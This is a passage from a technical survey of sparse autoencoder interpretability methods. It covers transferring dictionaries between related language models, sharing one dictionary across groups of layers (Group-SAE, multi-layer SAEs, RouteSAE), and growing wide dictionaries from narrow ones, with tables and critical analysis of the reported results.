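Chen and colleagues tested the method on three pairs of models: Pythia-70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each pair, they picked a layer in the smaller model and matched it with the layer in the larger model whose activations had the strongest linear relationship to its own. They then trained both maps together on activations from 180,000 samples of web text. Two of the four loss terms measure how well each map predicts the other model's activation for the same token, and the other two measure how closely a round trip through both maps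 recovers the original activation. The round trip matters because, if the source dictionary were perfect, the mapped dictionary's reconstruction would be exactly the round trip of $h$.

The mapped dictionaries did poorly before further training. The table compares each source dictionary, run on its own model, with its mapped version, run on the larger model. The loss columns give the rise in next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

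| Pair | FVU, source | FVU, mapped | Loss rise, source | Loss rise, mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M to 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Chen and colleagues attribute some of the increase in next-token prediction loss to the difference in dimensions. A dictionary from Pythia-70M can only read and write within a 512-dimensional part of Pythia-160M's 768-dimensional space. But their round-trip test suggests that this explains little of the increase. Mapping Pythia-160M's activations down and back up without the dictionary raised the loss by only 0.15, compared with 2.16 with the dictionary. For GPT-2 medium, the figures are 0.04 and 0.96. A likelier cause is that the larger model's activations, once mapped down, differ from those the source dictionary was trained on. On Gemma,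 the round trip explains more of the increase, about 0.30 of the 0.85.

Further training made the mapped weights useful. On Pythia-160M, Chen and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of 4,096 to 65,536 latents, starting from either mapped or random weights. The 30 to 50% saving described earlier comes from this comparison, though their abstract mentions only the 50% figure.

Fitting the maps took an estimated $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ operations, about 1% of the estimated $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ for a full training run with 32,768 latents. The training estimate doesn't match the stated run length of 4 billion tokens in 120,000 steps, because it corresponds to roughly 0.5 billion tokens, or 4,096 per step. If the run used 4 billion tokens, fitting the maps took closer to 0.1% of its compute. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps can use more compute than the better initialization saves.

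The saving also assumes the source dictionary already exists. Training the one for Pythia-70M took an estimated $8.2 \times 10^{16}$ operations, more than half as many as a full run on Pythia-160M. Someone who trained it only to provide a starting point would use more compute overall. The estimates exclude the compute for running the language models, because Chen and colleagues assume the activations are already stored.

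Dead latents in the source dictionary tend to stay dead after mapping, so the warm-started dictionaries ended up with more of them than those trained from scratch. Chen and colleagues had switched off the extra loss term that revives dead latents, and they suggest restoring it but didn't test this. The warm start's advantage also seems to shrink with longer training. They fitted curves in which the error falls as a power of compute. The exponent was 0.14 for the mapped start and 0.16 for random weights on Pythia, and 0.10 and 0.15 on GPT-2, so the error fell more slowly from the mapped start. The fits are rough, but they show no sign that the warm start leads to a better final dictionary.

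### Which features survive the map

To see which latents transfer well, Chen and colleagues used another language model to rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They classed latents that fired on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural and the rest as semantic. They then measured how strongly each latent's estimated effect on the next-token prediction correlated between the two models.

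On the GPT-2 pair, structural latents transferred fairly consistently. Many semantic latents transferred very well, but many others hardly transferred at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their additional dimensions mainly for more specific meanings, which a smaller model's dictionary would lack. However, the classification is noisy, and "semantic" includes every latent without a consistent structural pattern.

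They also examined a few latents with known functions. Two in GPT-2 small have the characteristics of entropy features, which are thought to regulate the model's confidence without favouring particular words. Both kept these characteristics in GPT-2 medium. Another latent, which makes an attention head less active, still had this effect after the transfer, but it also made a head in GPT-2 medium more active, and they could not explain why.

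In a related experiment, transfer varied widely by language. Chen and colleagues took directions that make Gemma 2 2B answer in a given language, computed from average activations rather than a dictionary, and mapped them to Gemma 2 9B. The mapped German direction produced German answers 83% of the time, close to the 85% for a direction computed in the larger model. For Greek, the figures were 4% and 87%. Languages more common in the web text generally transferred better. Rare features contribute little to the average squared error, so minimizing that error does little to ensure that they are mapped accurately. The same would apply to the rare latents of a mapped dictionary.

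### Whether the same map would help between layers

All of these maps connect different models. Nobody appears to have fitted one between two layers of the same model and used it to transfer a dictionary. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) learns sparse features at one layer to predict the activations at the next, but it gives each layer its own encoder and decoder weights, so it doesn't reuse an existing dictionary.

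The test would be easier between layers than between models. Both layers have the same number of dimensions, so a map need not discard any, and one pass of the language model supplies both sets of activations. A plain copy also serves as a baseline, because it is equivalent to using a map that changes nothing. A researcher could score a plain copy, a copy with corrected scale and biases, and a fully mapped copy before training any of them.

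The map might add little, though. A feature that passes through the residual stream unchanged keeps its direction and needs no rotation. In forward transfer, $T_\downarrow$ would predict the earlier layer's vector from the later one, which would filter out much of what the later layer had added. The dictionary would still have to learn that part by training. A map should help most where the model rewrites existing features along new directions, but how often this happens between neighbouring layers is an open question.

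### Moving from a base model to its chat version

Dictionaries sometimes need no correction. The best-known case is transfer between base and chat models, though for Mistral-7B the result depends on the measure. Kissane and colleagues found that the chat model had a next-token loss of 1.80 with the base dictionary and 1.78 with its own. But the base dictionary explained 60.9% of the variance instead of 69.2%, and it used 126 latents per token instead of 101. One would expect this if the directions were slightly rotated and the extra latents made up part of the difference.

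These figures exclude tokens with abnormally long activation vectors. Such tokens make up about 0.2% of the total in Mistral's chat model, and nearly all are line breaks or the marker that opens a text. Including them lowered the variance explained by the base dictionary to 32.2%. The failure on Gemma v1 2B was worse. When Kissane and colleagues applied its chat dictionary to the base model, 6,928 of the 32,768 latents fired on an average token, which suggests that the thresholds no longer fit the activations. They attribute the failure to an unusually large difference between the two models' weights, but don't separate the effects of scale, offset and rotation.

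A short round of fine-tuning repaired most of the damage on Mistral. The researchers trained the base dictionary on 5 million of the chat model's activations, compared with 800 million for the dictionary trained from scratch. With the abnormal tokens included, explained variance rose from 32.2% to 65.4%, compared with 69.4% from scratch, and the number of active latents fell to 86. Fine-tuning used 160 times fewer tokens but only about 10 times fewer updates, because its batch size was 256 instead of 4,096. The researchers did not check whether the fine-tuned latents were as easy to interpret.

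Later work also found that the outcome depends on the model. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports reasonable transfer on Mistral-7B but severe degradation on Gemma-2b. Comparisons of individual latents suggested that some features may carry over even on Gemma, where the dictionary as a whole performed badly. If so, a dictionary with poor reconstruction may still work as a starting point.

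Chat models also process text that base models rarely see, such as the markers that separate speakers. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Training Superior Sparse Autoencoders for Instruct Models*, compared texts for training dictionaries on chat-tuned models. They did not test copied base weights, but their results can help in choosing text for fine-tuning. In one dictionary for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training on whole, separately processed conversations cut the squared error on special tokens about 23-fold compared with ordinary pretraining text (reported as base-2 logarithms, 0.65 against 5.20). The effect over all tokens was much smaller, and in one Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct dictionary, pretraining text gave an error about 20% higher. A base dictionary may therefore do well on a chat model's ordinary words but still need fine-tuning on real conversations before it is used to study the markers.

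### How good the starting point has to be

A trained sparse autoencoder's decoder can be a useful starting point for classical dictionary learning even when its directions are inaccurate. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* attributes sparse autoencoders' failure on new combinations of familiar concepts mainly to the directions they learn. On synthetic data with 100 underlying variables, the ReLU and JumpReLU decoders were much further from the true directions than the TopK decoder described earlier, but starting from them still saved roughly 20 to 50 rounds of updates, with no loss of final quality.

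The advantage disappeared with 5,000 or more variables, and neither starting point led to a good dictionary. At 5,000 variables, the learned columns had a cosine of about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true directions. A cosine of 0.3 leaves 91% of a feature's variance unexplained, by the formula at the start of this section, so there was little useful structure to copy.

An initial dictionary can also match the features fairly well on average and still save almost no training time. In 2023, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly* tested initializing the dictionary with data samples. On toy data with known features, this gave an MMCS of about 0.65 before any training, compared with less than 0.30 for the usual random initialization. But once MMCS passed 0.95, the randomly initialized dictionary always improved faster. The paper suggests this is because random samples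 mostly contain common features, while rare features take longest to learn. Choosing samples likely to contain rare features gave a speedup of up to about 10%, but the gains appeared and disappeared erratically as the settings changed.

A trained dictionary should do better than raw samples here because its training has already used many tokens to learn rare features. That advantage depends on whether the map to the new activation space preserves the rare directions, and the Greek steering result suggests that a map fitted to minimize average error may lose them.

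## One dictionary for several similar layers

A group dictionary is a single SAE trained on activations from several layers and used for all of them. The layers share every encoder row, decoder column and bias, whereas a warm start still produces a separate dictionary for every layer. A crosscoder is different again because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each layer, as Shi, Li and colleagues explain in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025).

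Sharing should work best among similar layers, so the layers must first be grouped. *Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups* (Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari, 2024) proposed clustering layers by angular distance and tested this on Pythia-160M. The extended version, *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi et al., EMNLP, November 2025), covers three models and adds a rule for choosing the number of groups.

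### Choosing the groups

The procedure has four steps.

1. Run 10 million tokens through the model and compute the average angular distance between every pair of layers.
2. Set the last layer aside and put each of the others in a group of its own.
3. Merge the two closest groups, and repeat until only one is left. The distance between two groups is the largest distance between a layer in one and a layer in the other, a rule known as complete linkage.
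4. Score the partition at each stage, and choose the one with the fewest groups whose score is below 0.2.

Complete linkage prevents groups in which each layer is close to the next but the first and last are far apart. Merging step by step also avoids searching through every possible grouping. The 23 layers of Pythia-410M that remain after step 2 can be split into nine groups of consecutive layers in 319,770 ways.

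The score in step 4 is the average maximum angular distance (AMAD). For each group, take the distance between its two least similar layers, then average over the $G$ groups:

$$\text{AMAD}(G) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\ \max_{i,j \,\in\, g} d(i,j)$$

A group with one layer contributes zero. Multiplying a published AMAD value by $G$ gives the sum of the groups' maximum distances, and the change in that sum from one stage to the next gives the effect of each merger. The sequence below covers the 11 clustered layers of Pythia-160M, numbered 0 to 10. The distances are approximate because the AMAD values are rounded.

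| Groups left | Merger | Largest distance in the merged group | AMAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 with 1 | 0.19 | 0.019 |
| 9 | 3 with 4 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 8 | 5 with 6 | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 9 with 10 | 0.23 | 0.118 |
| 6 | 7 with 8 | 0.25 | 0.179 |
| 5 | 2 with 0 and 1 | 0.27 | 0.231 |

Dividing the layers into five groups gives a score of 0.231, which is too high, and dividing them into six gives 0.179, so the rule selects six. Five of the six groups are pairs of layers, and the other contains only layer 2.

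The threshold is less strict than it looks. Four of the five pairs are at or above 0.2, and the average is below 0.2 only because layer 2, which is a group by itself, contributes a zero. If the average included only groups of two or more layers, the six-group partition would score about 0.215 and the five-group partition 0.231, so neither would meet the threshold. AMAD also weights every group equally, so a loose group of four layers counts no more than a single layer.

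The rule gives these partitions for the three models:

| Model | Groups | AMAD | AMAD with one group fewer | Layers grouped together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 0.179 | 0.231 | 0–1, 2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8, 9–10 |
| Pythia-410M | 9 | 0.187 | 0.202 | 0–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–10, 11–12, 13–15, 16–18, 19–20, 21–22 |
| Pythia-1B | 6 | 0.191 | 0.225 | 0–1, 2–4, 5–8, 9–10, 11–12, 13–14 |

For Pythia-410M, eight groups miss the threshold by only 0.002.

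All three partitions leave out the last layer because its angular distance from every other layer is unusually large. This is likely because the residual stream after the last layer holds only the model's next-token prediction, with no intermediate results for later layers to use (Lawson, Farnik et al., 2024, *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*). The last layer therefore needs its own dictionary, and a complete set has 7 dictionaries instead of 12 for Pythia-160M, 10 instead of 24 for Pythia-410M, and 7 instead of 16 for Pythia-1B.

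### Training on a mixture of layers

Ghilardi and colleagues used TopK dictionaries with 128 active latents and an expansion factor of 16, which gave 12,288 latents for the smallest model and 32,768 for the largest. They trained each group dictionary and each single-layer dictionary on 1 billion activation vectors from the Pile. For a group dictionary, each vector came from a randomly chosen layer in the group, so every batch mixed layers.

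They also rescaled the activations to a mean squared length of 1. Scale matters more for a group dictionary than for an ordinary one because residual stream vectors get longer with depth. Without a per-layer correction, the deeper layers in a group would contribute most of the squared error, and training would favour them. Lawson and colleagues standardize activation vectors before encoding them, and they train on FVU instead of the raw squared error for the same reason.

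Layers can still have different average activations after rescaling. A group dictionary has only one decoder bias to centre all of them, so some latents have to represent the differences. A researcher could avoid this by first subtracting each layer's own average, which would require storing one vector per layer.

### The penalty for sharing

Ghilardi and colleagues trained group dictionaries for every possible number of groups and plotted the results against AMAD. Both FVU and ΔCE (the relative rise in next-token loss) worsened as the groups became looser, and worsened faster once AMAD passed about 0.2. A single dictionary for all the clustered layers did worst on both measures.

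Ghilardi and colleagues report that, with the number of groups the rule selects, FVU was about 0.015 higher and ΔCE about 0.62 percentage points higher than with one dictionary per layer, for all three models. The group dictionaries' FVU was 0.108, 0.138 and 0.182, from the smallest model to the largest, which puts the per-layer dictionaries near 0.093, 0.123 and 0.167. Sharing dictionaries thus increased reconstruction error by roughly 9 to 16%. ΔCE rose from between 5 and 6% to about 6%, an increase of about a ninth. Many uses could tolerate these increases, but the paper's conclusion overstates the result when it says "without compromising reconstruction quality".

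The penalty is still small given how much the layers differ. The activation vectors at layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M are about 45 degrees apart, so a dictionary that could reconstruct only what the two vectors have in common would do far worse than a group dictionary, which can hold latents for both layers.

Ghilardi and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.2 by looking at the curves for these three models, then evaluated it on the same models. The turning point might come at a different AMAD in a model whose neighbouring layers are more alike, because the rule would produce larger groups, with more layers sharing the same number of latents. Checking this on one new model would require training several partitions, which would use much of the compute that grouping is meant to save.

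Ghilardi and colleagues were more optimistic about very large groups in the 2024 version. They tested one to five groups on Pythia-160M, using JumpReLU dictionaries with an expansion factor of 8, and reported that even a single dictionary for 11 layers didn't dramatically affect reconstruction. However, all of these partitions are above the 0.2 threshold by the later distance measurements.

Group dictionaries were about as faithful as the per-layer dictionaries, or slightly more so, on the three circuit tasks from the layer-to-layer experiments. The number of groups made little difference. The top 5% of active latents recovered 75% of the baseline performance on average. Setting only the top 10 latents to their average values caused a severe drop, so a few latents carried much of the information needed for each task.

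The two versions give conflicting results for the single-group case, probably in part because they use different measures. The 2024 version reported the CE-loss score, on which almost any dictionary does well. Its JumpReLU dictionaries could also activate more latents to handle mixed layers, whereas a TopK dictionary always activates 128. The circuit tasks are too narrow to show damage to most of the features in ordinary text. The later results are the better guide for deciding how many layers to group.

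### Other ways to spend the same compute

Grouping layers by similarity is worthwhile only if it works better than simpler ways to cut compute by the same amount. Ghilardi and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. One splits the layers into the same number of groups, nearly equal in size, without regard to similarity. The other keeps a dictionary for every layer but makes each one narrower, with an expansion factor between 6 and 9 instead of 16. Lower is better for all values in the table.

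| Method | 160M FVU | 160M ΔCE | 410M FVU | 410M ΔCE | 1B FVU | 1B ΔCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups chosen by AMAD | 0.108 | 6.01% | 0.138 | 5.94% | 0.182 | 6.43% |
| Evenly spaced groups | 0.114 | 5.40% | 0.145 | 6.01% | 0.189 | 6.63% |
| Narrower dictionary per layer | 0.115 | 7.37% | 0.146 | 7.10% | 0.188 | 8.10% |

The groups chosen by AMAD have the best value in every column except ΔCE on Pythia-160M, where evenly spaced groups are better by 0.61 points. If the average penalty of 0.62 points holds for this model, its full set of per-layer dictionaries would have scored about 5.39%, and the evenly spaced groups would have been practically as good as no grouping.

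Ghilardi and colleagues attribute the exception to how they chose the groups rather than to grouping itself. But their partition of Pythia-160M and an even split both divide the 11 layers into five pairs and one single layer, so they can differ only in which layer is alone and therefore how the others pair up. Either shifting a few boundaries by one layer changes ΔCE as much as grouping does, or ΔCE varies this much between training runs. Repeating both partitions with several random seeds would distinguish these explanations.

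Choosing similar layers accounts for nearly all of the improvement in FVU but little of the improvement in ΔCE. Evenly spaced groups have almost the same FVU as the narrower dictionaries (slightly better on two models, slightly worse on the third). For ΔCE, however, evenly spaced groups already provide 1.09 of the 1.16 points gained over narrower dictionaries on Pythia-410M, and 1.47 of 1.67 on Pythia-1B. A researcher who skipped the clustering and paired neighbouring layers would therefore get most of the benefit for next-token performance.

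### Tokens per layer

Each group dictionary trained on 1 billion activation vectors, whatever the size of its group, so each layer in a pair supplied about 500 million. In the four-layer groups (layers 7 to 10 of Pythia-410M and layers 5 to 8 of Pythia-1B), each layer supplied about 250 million. Each per-layer dictionary used for comparison trained on 1 billion vectors from a single layer.

The 0.015 FVU penalty therefore combines the effects of sharing weights and of training on less data from each layer. A latent that is useful in all four layers still learns from the full billion vectors. One that is useful in only one layer, and fires there once in a million tokens, gets about 250 examples instead of 1,000. It also competes for a place in the dictionary with latents that are useful in the other three layers.

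The turning point has the same problem, because reducing the number of groups both raises AMAD and leaves fewer vectors per layer. With a single group, each clustered layer of Pythia-160M supplies about 91 million vectors, and each layer of Pythia-410M about 43 million. The steeper decline above an AMAD of 0.2 could come from dissimilar layers, too little data, too few latents per layer, or all three. The best evidence that similarity itself matters is the comparison with evenly spaced groups, which keeps the number of groups the same. Grouping similar layers instead lowered FVU by 0.006 or 0.007 on each of the three models.

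The missing baseline is a set of full-width dictionaries, one per layer, each trained for less time. The compute used to train the chosen groups would be enough to train a separate dictionary for every clustered layer on about 545 million vectors for Pythia-160M, 391 million for Pythia-410M and 400 million for Pythia-1B. If a dictionary's error has almost stopped falling by then, stopping early would save as much compute as grouping and still give each layer its own weights.

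This comparison might have needed no extra training. Ghilardi and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, so a per-layer dictionary 400 million vectors into its run is the same as one from a run that ended there. Measuring its error at that point would have been enough.

A fuller test could use layers 5 to 8 of Pythia-1B and compare four options:

- a group dictionary trained on 1 billion vectors, as in the published experiment
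- four separate dictionaries trained on 250 million vectors each
- a group dictionary trained on 4 billion vectors, 1 billion from each layer
- four separate dictionaries trained on 1 billion vectors each

If the first option beats the second, sharing makes better use of limited compute. If the third matches the fourth, the published penalty came from too little data. The third option uses about as much training compute as the fourth, though, so the only saving would be having fewer latents to label.

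### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson and colleagues did something close to the third option for a whole model, training one dictionary, which they call a multi-layer SAE, on the residual stream of every layer, including the last. Each token supplied one training vector per layer, so 1 billion tokens gave 12 billion vectors for a 12-layer model. Each layer therefore contributed as much data as it would have to its own dictionary. They wanted to follow features through the model rather than save compute, and they note that training the multi-layer SAE takes about as much compute as training one ordinary dictionary per layer.

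Their standard dictionaries had an expansion factor of 64 and 32 active latents. For Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M, they also trained a dictionary for each layer with the same settings. The shared dictionary performed about as well on each layer as that layer's own, and it performed more consistently across layers than any single-layer dictionary. This comparison leaves out the last layer. The results appear in colour-coded charts, where a penalty as small as 0.015 in FVU would be hard to see.

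This looks much better than the single-group result from Ghilardi and colleagues, in which one dictionary for all the clustered layers was clearly the worst choice. On Pythia-160M, Lawson and colleagues used 11 times as many vectors per layer and four times as many latents (49,152 against 12,288). Both differences would help a shared dictionary, and nobody has varied them separately. The result shows that one set of weights can serve dissimilar layers reasonably well if the dictionary is wide enough and trained on enough data. That makes it more likely that part of the penalty in *Group-SAE* comes from the fixed budget of 1 billion vectors.

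The evidence is weaker for larger models. FVU stayed between 0.081 and 0.106 for five Pythia models from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but it was 0.210 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.299 for Llama 3.2 3B. Gemma's dictionary improved so slowly that Lawson and colleagues extended its training to about 2.5 billion tokens. Even then, replacing an activation with its reconstruction raised the next-token loss by 1.48, compared with about 0.4 for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They didn't train single-layer dictionaries for Gemma or Llama with the same settings. The extra error may therefore come from sharing one dictionary across layers, or these models may be harder to reconstruct with 32 active latents.

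Widening the shared dictionary generally reduced the error, but at the largest widths the error on the last layer rose again. Lawson and colleagues link this rise to changes in the number of dead latents, which they trace to the larger scale of the last layer's activations. The result supports leaving out the last layer, as *Group-SAE* does.

Lawson and colleagues also tried to make the layers more alike before encoding them. A tuned lens is a learned affine map that translates a layer's activations into the form used at the final layer. They applied each layer's published lens before the shared encoder and its inverse after the decoder. This resembles the mapping between models in the previous section, with the maps fixed before the dictionary starts training.

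| Model | FVU, plain | FVU, with lens | Loss rise, plain | Loss rise, with lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.097 | 0.030 | 0.565 | 0.274 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.432 | −0.080 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.414 | 0.827 |

The FVU columns aren't directly comparable, because Lawson and colleagues measured the error in the transformed space when they used the lens. The loss columns are comparable but inconsistent. The lens halved the loss rise on the smallest model and doubled it on the largest. On Pythia-160M the loss fell below that of the untouched model, which is odd for a lossy reconstruction. One possible explanation is that inverting the lens magnifies errors in some directions, which could turn a small error in the transformed space into a large one in the residual stream. On these results, a tuned lens isn't a dependable way to make dissimilar layers share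 a dictionary.

Lawson and colleagues began by joining the vectors from all layers into one long vector and encoding that. They gave this up because a single set of latent values then describes every layer and can't show how a token's features change with depth. This approach also requires activations from the whole model, even to study one layer. A group dictionary avoids both problems because its encoder processes each layer's vector separately.

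### Choosing a layer for each token

Shi, Li and colleagues developed RouteSAE, which also shares one dictionary among layers but applies it to only one layer for each token. Its router adds up the token's residual stream vectors from the eligible layers and multiplies the sum by a small learned matrix to get a score for each layer. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. RouteSAE then takes the vector from the layer with the highest probability, multiplies it by that probability, and passes it to a TopK dictionary. The router and the dictionary are trained together.

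The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, about 100 million training tokens, and layers from a quarter to three-quarters of the way through the model. At the same L0, replacing the activation selected by the learned router with the shared dictionary's reconstruction changed the model's predictions less than using a standard dictionary's reconstruction at layer 11. A router that treated all layers equally did worse than both the learned router and the standard dictionary.

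That control resembles a group dictionary, since *Group-SAE* also picks layers at random during training. It suggests that sharing across half of a model's layers does some harm when training is short. But the comparison replaces activations at different depths, and the same error may do more damage at one depth than at another. RouteSAE also can't replace a full set of dictionaries, because it reconstructs only one layer per token.

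### Shared latents with separate adapters

Newer methods keep the dictionary shared but give each source of activations some weights of its own. *SharedSAE* (2026) does this for diffusion models, sharing one dictionary across several blocks and different stages of image generation. A small adapter for each block adjusts that block's activations before they reach the shared encoder. An extra term in the training loss pulls each block's average latent values toward those of the middle block, so that the blocks use the same latents where possible.

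An unrelated method with the same name, *SharedSAE* (2026), shares a dictionary among different language models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, which map its activations into and out of the dictionary. Earlier dictionaries shared across models reconstructed activations less well when only one model was available to select the latents. The new method addresses this with model dropout during training, so each model learns to select the shared latents by itself. Once the dictionary is trained, a researcher can freeze it and add another model by training only that model's encoder and decoder.

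The same approach could work for layers. After training a group dictionary on layers 5 to 8, a researcher could freeze it and fit a small adapter for layer 9, or give each layer in the group its own scale and offset. Even a full matrix for each layer of Pythia-1B would be much smaller than a new dictionary, with about 4 million weights in each direction compared with 134 million. The matrix would also relax the main restriction of *Group-SAE*, which is that layers up to 45 degrees apart must use exactly the same directions. Ghilardi and colleagues tested only shared weights without adapters, and only on Pythia models. They suggest trying Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral next.

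## Growing a wide dictionary from a narrow one

Growing a dictionary means initializing a wide dictionary from the latents of a narrow one trained on the same layer, instead of from random weights. The activations stay the same, unlike when copying between layers, so the old directions, biases and thresholds still fit. The difficulty is giving the new latents useful starting values.

### Three ways to add latents

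The simplest way to widen a dictionary is to keep every old encoder row and decoder column and fill the remaining places with random values. The old latents work from the first step, but the new ones add noise, because a latent with value $f$ and decoder column $d$ adds $f\,d$ to the reconstruction whenever it fires. Setting the new decoder columns to zero removes this noise, but it also stops the reconstruction error from reaching the new encoder rows at the first step, since the error reaches each row only through its decoder column. The only gradient on a new row then comes from an L1 penalty, which pushes the latent toward switching off. Many dictionaries also hold every decoder column at length 1, which rules out zero columns. In a TopK dictionary, a new latent with a zero column can still worsen the reconstruction by taking a slot from an old latent that was contributing to it.

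The second way fills the new slots in the dictionary with copies of old latents, each changed slightly so that the copies can diverge. The new latents then fire on real activations from the start, so fewer should die.

The third way freezes the old dictionary and trains new latents on whatever it fails to reconstruct. If $\hat{x}$ is the old reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$ its error, and $\hat{e}$ the new latents' output, then

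$$\|x - (\hat{x} + \hat{e})\|_2^2 = \|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

Training new latents on the narrow dictionary's reconstruction error is the same reconstruction problem as training them on the full activation alongside the frozen old latents. The two can differ only in how they limit the number of active latents. Because the old weights don't change, existing labels for the old latents should stay valid. But the old latents can't adjust to the new ones, even where splitting a broad latent into two specific ones would be better.

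### What duplication does to a latent

Take a latent with value $f$ and a decoder column $d$ of length 1, and replace it with two copies whose encoder rows and biases are half as large. In a ReLU dictionary, each copy has the value $f/2$, which gives

$$\tfrac{f}{2}\,d + \tfrac{f}{2}\,d = f\,d, \qquad \left|\tfrac{f}{2}\right| + \left|\tfrac{f}{2}\right| = f$$

Replacing a latent with two copies that each activate at half the original strength leaves the output and the L1 penalty unchanged, but raises the latent's contribution to L0 from 1 to 2. Duplicating every latent in a dictionary with an L0 of 40 would raise L0 to 80 without adding information. In a JumpReLU dictionary, each copy also needs half the original threshold, and the penalty for the duplicated latent doubles because it counts active latents.

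*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2016) introduced the idea of growing a network without changing its output. It copies a hidden unit and divides the unit's outgoing weights between the copies. In an SAE the outgoing weights are the decoder columns, so dividing them would leave both copies with the full value $f$ and double the L1 penalty. Halving the encoder weights instead suits an SAE better, and it also works when the decoder columns must have length 1.

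With TopK, neither version preserves the output unless $k$ also increases. Suppose $k$ is 3 and four latents have the values 7, 5, 4 and 3, so the first three are active. If two copies with the value 3.5 replace the strongest latent, the top three values are 5, 4 and 3.5. Only one copy is active, and half of the strongest latent's contribution is lost. If the copies instead keep the value 7 and have half-length columns, they take two of the three slots, and the latent with the value 4 drops out. Duplicating every latent and doubling $k$ preserves the output but doubles the L0.

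The copies also have no reason to become different. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the reconstruction. When copy $i$ is active, its decoder column $d_i$ and encoder row $w_i$ receive the gradients

$$\nabla_{d_i}\mathcal{L} = f_i\, g, \qquad \nabla_{w_i}\mathcal{L} = (d_i \cdot g + \lambda)(x - b_d)$$

Both copies of a latent have the same $f_i$ and $d_i$, so they get the same updates and stay identical throughout training. The dictionary has twice as many latents but can't represent anything new.

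Adding a small vector to one copy's encoder row and subtracting it from the other's breaks the symmetry, and in a ReLU dictionary this need not change the output. Activations of 2 and 2 might become 2.3 and 1.7, which still sum to 4, and because the two decoder columns are still equal, the reconstruction is unchanged. But the columns now receive different gradients. The reconstruction stays the same wherever both copies remain active. On inputs where the perturbation switches one of them off, the output changes slightly, and the copies can begin to split.

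### Evidence from growing language models

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, studied the same problem in language models, which have no sparsity penalty. Halfway through training on 200 billion tokens, they doubled the width of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. Plain copying did worse than adding random weights of a suitable scale, even though copying better preserved the model's output at the moment of growth. The jump in loss right after growth didn't predict the final loss.

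Optimizers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients for every weight. To make the copied weights diverge from the originals, Yu and colleagues kept these averages for the originals and set them to zero for the copies, so equal gradients led to unequal updates. They also raised the copies' learning rate to 1.3 times the current rate over 250 steps, then let it decay as usual. The copies did not diverge when both halves were given the same averages or both were reset to zero. If a published dictionary includes only the weights, both halves start with averages of zero, and a researcher growing it has to break the symmetry some other way.

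Widening only the experts of a trained narrow model took 20% less compute than training the wide model from scratch on the same number of tokens. Widening only the main activation vector took 25% less, and widening both took 35% less. These figures include the compute for the narrow model. The final loss was slightly higher than from scratch in all three cases, though the grown models did better on average on downstream tests. With both widened, the loss was 2.242, compared with 2.223 from scratch and 2.262 for plain copying, so the remedy closed about half of the gap between copying and training from scratch.

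By the same counting, doubling an SAE's width halfway through its training tokens saves 25% of the dictionary's own compute, because the first half of training uses half as much compute per token. This assumes the grown dictionary ends up as good on the same number of tokens, which the language-model results make plausible but don't establish. Duplicates cause a problem for SAEs that they don't cause for language models, because an SAE has to keep few latents active.

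### How latents change with width

Growing a narrow dictionary into a wide one saves training only if the old latents resemble those a wide dictionary would learn from scratch.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) gives an example of feature splitting. A narrow dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A wider dictionary had three latents for the same text: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encoded ordinary characters. A copy of the old latent would be a reasonable starting point for training any of the three.

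In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should detect because a more specific latent fires instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes a latent that seemed to detect words beginning with S but didn't fire on "short". A latent specific to "short" fired instead, and its direction already included the "starts with S" part. This makes the code sparser, since one latent fires rather than two, but someone who relied on the general latent would miss those cases. Growing a dictionary with trainable old weights allows absorption, because the general latent can stop firing on particular words once new latents are added. If the old encoder rows stay frozen, a general ReLU or JumpReLU latent keeps firing wherever it fired before. With TopK, new latents could still push it out of the active set.

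Latents can also combine. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active. The larger dictionary is sparser but has learned nothing new about colours or shapes.

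To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder columns of a 49,152-latent dictionary for GPT-2 small. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them per column. It broke an "Einstein" latent down into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Its directions resembled those of an ordinary dictionary with 3,072 latents, so parts of the narrow dictionary seem to reappear inside the wide one. But the match is loose, and the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the columns. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini identified the latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

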